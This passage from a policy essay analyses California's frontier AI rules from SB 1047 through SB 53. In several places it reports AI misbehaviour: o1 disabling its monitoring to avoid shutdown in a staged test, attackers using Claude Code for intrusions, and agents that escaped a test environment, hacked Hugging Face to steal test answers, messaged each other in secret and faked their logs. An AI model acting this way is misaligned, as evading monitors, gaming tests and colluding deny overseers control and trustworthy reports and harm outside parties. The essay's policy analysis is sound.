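The obvious alternative to regulating models by size is to regulate how they are used, and Newsom seemed to lean that way. Rozenshtein liked the idea for professions such as law, since lawyers already have a duty to check what they file. It works much less well for the harms SB 1047 was about. Alexander gave the example of terrorists who fine-tune a model to build a bioweapon and would be unlikely to obey California's rules about permitted uses. Ball had a different objection. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written the day after the veto, he called Newsom wise to reject such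 a sweeping bill but warned that use-based rules could create too much paperwork for ordinary businesses. He noted that companies bidding for state contracts in California already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

The academic literature has a better answer to Newsom's demand for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because documentation, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. Casper and his colleagues accept that cost and computing power are imperfect proxies for risk, but they think an error is negligible if it only makes a company file some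 unnecessary paperwork.

SB 1047 contained both process and substantive rules. The requirement to publish an SSP was a process rule, and size was a reasonable way to choose who should do the testing that would reveal a model's actual risk. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive. Newsom's argument therefore has some force against the release ban but very little against the SSPs, which he said he wanted. However, Casper and colleagues understate the cost of some process rules, such as annual audits, which cost more than filing a registration form.

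### Where they actually disagreed

Anthropic and Newsom both saw value in acting early, at least on paper, but they disagreed about the threshold. Newsom wanted it to identify dangerous models. Anthropic accepted one that identified developers with enough money to comply, and left each developer to determine in its SSP which models were dangerous. They also drew opposite conclusions from the speed of AI progress. Anthropic saw it as a reason to pass a flexible law that let companies revise their own protocols, while Newsom wanted more analysis before choosing a framework.

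Trust in how the bill would be implemented mattered a great deal to Anthropic's verdict, but Newsom's message doesn't mention it. This is odd, because the restraint Anthropic asked for would have had to come partly from his own administration. He would have appointed five of the nine members of the Board of Frontier Models, and the Government Operations Agency answered to him. He did not control the Attorney General, whom Californians elect separately, and later governors would have inherited his powers over the board and the agency. Ball doubted the agency's competence as well as its restraint. On The Cognitive Revolution, he described it as a back office for personnel and IT, and feared that its guidance might become either a tool for interest groups or a box-ticking exercise that made everyone complacent.

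After the veto, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the SSP requirement a "prerequisite" for a thriving AI industry and welcomed Newsom's agreement that rules were needed. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the 2024 effort. This was harsher than its August 2024 letter, which had praised SB 1047 for letting each company decide the details of its SSP.

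### Did the dangerous capabilities arrive?

Anthropic told Newsom that its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts showed a trend toward serious misuse becoming possible, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". Evidence for this forecast appeared near the start of that period, which runs from August 2025 to August 2027, though the forecast was so hedged that three uneventful years would not have refuted it.

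In biology, the evidence concerned what models might be able to do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In July, OpenAI took a comparable precaution with its ChatGPT agent, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company reported an attack. They acted because their tests no longer gave them enough confidence to release a model without extra protection.

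People had already misused a model successfully in cyberattacks. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had attacked about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for most of the work. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites press reports on this attack and on both companies' biological safeguards. The intrusions did real harm, but Anthropic reported nothing close to what SB 1047 defined as a critical harm.

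Anthropic's forecast was therefore right about cyber misuse within 15 months, and at least plausible about biology. This strengthens the case that the risk existed. It is weaker evidence that SB 1047 would have reduced that risk, because the attackers used a model from a company that already had an SSP and tested for dangerous capabilities.

Before the veto, Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* that anyone who thought waiting was too dangerous would have to believe that models would leap from harmless to catastrophic, escape effective control, and meet with indifference from governments for the 6 to 18 months this took. The events of 2025 fit Ball's view better than this scenario. The warnings came before any catastrophe, and California passed SB 53 within a year of the veto. The record on control is mixed. Ball had expected developers of closed models to notice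 misuse and stop it, and Anthropic did detect the attackers and ban their accounts, but only after they had broken into some of their targets.

Ball had different conditions for accepting a law like SB 1047. The first was that releasing a model without mandated testing would be wildly irresponsible, and by the end of 2025 this was at least partly met. Anthropic and OpenAI now considered their own test results too worrying to release certain models without special biological safeguards, although they had done that testing without a government mandate. Another condition was that a rich company would publish the weights of such a model anyway, and the two developers' disclosures can't show whether one would.

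## How did the California Report treat uncertain evidence, and what has SB 53 shown?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to advise him on rules for frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final version on June 17 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill, but SB 53 draws extensively on its recommendations, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

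### What counted as evidence

Newsom had asked for empirical analysis. Bommasani and colleagues took this to include historical cases, simulations and adversarial testing, in which researchers try to provoke a system into misbehaving. They saw no need to wait for measured harm, noting that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. In one adversarial test, researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model information indicating that its overseers were monitoring it and would shut it down if it pursued its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases.

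The nuclear example makes this look easier than it is, because physicists had a well-tested theory of how a bomb works. The o1 result shows that a behavior is possible in a staged setting, but not the yearly chance of a disaster, since nobody knows how often such settings will arise or how much damage a model would do in them. Bommasani and colleagues called AI's scientific foundations immature and accepted that tests like this one probably didn't show an immediate risk.

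They wanted policymakers to focus on marginal risk, comparing new models with older tools such as search engines. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 0.3% with existing tools and 0.5% once a new model is available. A rule that affects only that model can then reduce the chance by at most 0.2 percentage points. This comparison is useful, but the result depends on the baseline. If five successive models each add 0.1 points, the total rises by 0.5 points, but regulators who always count the previous model as an existing tool will see an increase of only 0.1 points from each release.

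Where the facts were missing, the working group recommended evidence-generating policy, meaning rules such as disclosure and incident reporting that produce the facts later decisions need. They didn't try to value it, but a simple version of the sum is possible. If q is the yearly chance that the new information leads to a better decision, and G is what that decision is worth, the policy pays for itself when

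q × G > C

If the policy hypothetically cost $20 million a year and the gain were $500 million, q would have to be at least 4%. So the policy can be worthwhile even if most reports change nothing, but it has to cover the events that would change somebody's mind.

### How "trust but verify" was meant to work

The working group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that developers know most about their own models, so the law should make them disclose what they know and other people should check it. Developers disclosed little at the time. A 2024 index gave 14 major developers an average score for transparency of 31% on how they reduced risks and 15% on their models' effects after release.

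Independent evaluators would do much of the checking. Developers' terms of service often prohibited safety research, so the California Report recommended a legal safe harbor for it. Whistleblowers could reveal what a company left out, and the report suggested protecting some who reported dangers that broke no law. Developers would have to report serious incidents, while users could do so voluntarily. The list of reportable harms would be narrow at first, so that trivial reports wouldn't obscure the important ones.

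The California Report expected these measures to be cheap, because companies already produced much of the information for internal use and an incident report costs nothing until there is an incident. That is reasonable for filling in the forms but less convincing for the other costs, because a company has to monitor for incidents whether or not one occurs, and lawyers will review anything it must publish. The report also cited an estimate that handling mandatory reports would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. That program covers far more companies than a frontier AI law would, so California's costs should be much smaller. But the report gives no calculation to support its statement that the federal program's benefits "likely far exceed" its costs.

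### The Stern Review and the seat belt

The working group's most direct cost-benefit argument comes from the Stern Review, a study of climate economics for the British government. The Stern Review estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of global GDP a year, while inaction would cost 5%, or up to 20% with wider damages included. On those figures, cutting emissions would break even if it prevented a fifth of the smaller loss or a twentieth of the larger one.

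Economists still disputed the answer. William Nordhaus, for example, objected to Stern's low discount rate, which determines how much future losses count today. At 1.4% a year, roughly Stern's rate, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $25. At 5%, it counts as less than $1. Discounting matters much less for AI, where the feared harms may be only years away, but the probabilities are far more uncertain. Stern could link estimates of emissions, warming and lost output, but nobody has an accepted way to estimate the yearly chance of a bioweapon attack from a model's test scores.

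The California Report estimates neither the cost of its recommendations nor the probability of the harms they might prevent, so it has no equivalent of Stern's 1% or 5%. Stern's example supports the general point that acting before harm arrives can be worthwhile, but its favorable ratio is specific to climate policy and can't be assumed to hold for AI policy.

Seat belts are an even easier case. Bommasani and colleagues cite a federal estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. At $10 million per life, that is about $89 billion a year. Americans buy roughly 15 million new vehicles annually, so seat belts would be worth buying even at nearly $6,000 a car. Regulators can make this calculation because crashes happen every day and engineers can stage more.

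The working group's main lesson from seat belts was that they make cars safer without interfering with transport. The analogy works for publishing a safety plan but poorly for SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because the ban could have kept the product from users altogether. The California Report acknowledged other differences between cars and AI, including that people can't opt out of AI's effects on society.

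The California Report's numbers for the internet are its weakest. It says that insecure early design costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", then puts consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Neither figure shows how much money better rules would have saved, or how they would have affected the internet's growth.

Some commenters on the draft thought its cases were selective. They argued that AI companies were more open than tobacco and oil companies had been, and that the working group had generally described policy successes but not failures. The final version disclaims any suggestion that AI companies share those industries' motives. The complaint about missing failures matters more for weighing costs and benefits. Tobacco and climate policy did fail, but because governments acted too late. No case shows a government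 acting too early, for instance by keeping a useful product off the market over a risk that never appeared. The choice of evidence also reflects hindsight, since the California Report praises ExxonMobil's internal climate models, which later warming proved right.

### How much evidence should a law need?

Casper and his co-authors went further than the working group. They warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for "evidence-based policy" to delay regulation. They also argued that demanding strong evidence before acting tends to make regulators neglect the risks that are hardest to study, and gives companies that control the evidence a reason not to look for it.

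During the fight over SB 1047, Ball argued that policy should react to known facts. Disclosure laws are the easiest to reconcile with that view because they help establish the facts. It is harder to agree on what to do if the disclosures are worrying but inconclusive, and the California Report doesn't set a level of evidence at which the state should move from disclosure to restrictions.

The working group also argued for acting soon because early choices are hard to reverse. But a badly designed early law can be hard to reverse too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie guide to implementing SB 53, warns against entrenching ineffective policies. The argument for acting soon is strongest for rules that are cheap and easy to amend.

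### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but its full duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the legislature's summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and may not punish protected whistleblowers.

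| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with a ban on release if an unreasonable risk remained | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
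| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The working group had advised against relying on computing power alone and against generic company-level thresholds, because a small company like China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. SB 53 combines a computing threshold with a revenue threshold, so a well-funded newcomer with a powerful model and little revenue does not have to publish a framework. This spares the companies least able to afford compliance, but their models could be as dangerous as those of companies with more revenue.

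SB 53 doesn't ban releases or create new liability for harm, so it largely avoids the losses from delayed or withheld models. It also doesn't directly restrict publishing a model's weights. Suppose ten large developers each spent $2 million a year on compliance, which is another invented figure. To cover that expense, the law would need to reduce the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by only 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,500. But its direct benefit is also smaller than SB 1047's, since a developer can satisfy SB 53 with a framework that does little to make its models safer.

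The legislature weakened "verify" most by removing the yearly independent audits that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required from 2030. ARI argued that compliance would now depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, with nobody routinely checking whether developers keep their promises. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

Late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower rules by limiting who qualified, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The enacted text protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who reports a violation of SB 53 to the government may still have protection under California's general whistleblower law. That engineer has less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no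 law, the situation the working group had worried about.

The penalty also isn't much of a deterrent by itself. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. If breaking a commitment saves the company $5 million, bad publicity might make it keep the commitment, but a single fine won't, even if the state is certain to find out.

### The remaining objections to its cost

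SB 53 dropped most of SB 1047's duties, so the objections to it were mainly about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting laws. Reporting an incident takes little paperwork. Counsel Stack reproduces the four required items: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Writing and updating a framework takes more work, but most large developers already had one.

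To protect trade secrets, the law lets companies redact what they publish and exempts incident reports from public records requests. These protections make disclosure less harmful to companies, but they also make it harder for outsiders to verify what companies report.

To reduce overlapping rules, OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a developer as compliant with California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law partly met this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting.

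Conflict between states has been limited so far. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and all three states define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). But reporting deadlines differ. New York gives developers 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), so a company covered by both SB 53 and New York's law has to meet the shorter deadline. Within California, SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

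Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that without it developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, thought SB 53 could be worthwhile. He later advised on the Carnegie guide and then joined OpenAI, while Cuéllar went to Anthropic. Their moves don't discredit their earlier work, but they show how few experts in this field stay independent of the companies.

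### What happened in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI's published framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, although it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The dispute is modest evidence that disclosure works, since outsiders could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it released. It also shows a weakness in enforcing companies' own promises, because vague ones are harder to break.

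SB 53 faced a much bigger test in July, when OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. On August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law.

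Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". In July, they thought it was unclear whether the hack met all these conditions, partly because nobody had said whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

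A later investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The case for deception is now much stronger than when the official testified. The state could still argue that the incident didn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it would be judging the incident's significance before receiving the report that would help it do so. The working group advised starting with a narrow definition, but SB 53's is so narrow that it may have excluded the kind of event that was most important for the law to cover.

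The public learned about the attack anyway, because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. The outside investigation was also voluntary, and OpenAI set its scope. It covered 18 days from June 26, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. An auditor with legal powers might have examined both the earlier activity and the company's response.

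Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right that the bill would have required reporting it, because its definition of a reportable incident included models acting on their own and serious failures of control, provided they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is much less clear that the bill would have prevented the hack, since a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that developed over a few weeks.

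In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes allegations that the company is a public nuisance and made deceptive promises about safety, but does not mention SB 53. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The nuisance claim fits the California Report's prediction that courts would apply older laws after the fact where specific rules were missing.

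There is much less evidence on costs. Neither Mission Local nor Arnold and Llerena give a measured compliance cost or an example of a developer leaving California or withholding a model because of SB 53. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August, according to Fortune (2026), but attributed the pause to the need for stronger security controls. The state isn't due to publish its first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports until 2027, so there is no official count of either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

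Since then, the pressure has been for stricter rules. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI had asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

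Illinois has already adopted the audit requirement that SB 53 left out. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, two years later than SB 1047's would have, and should provide the first real figures on what they cost.
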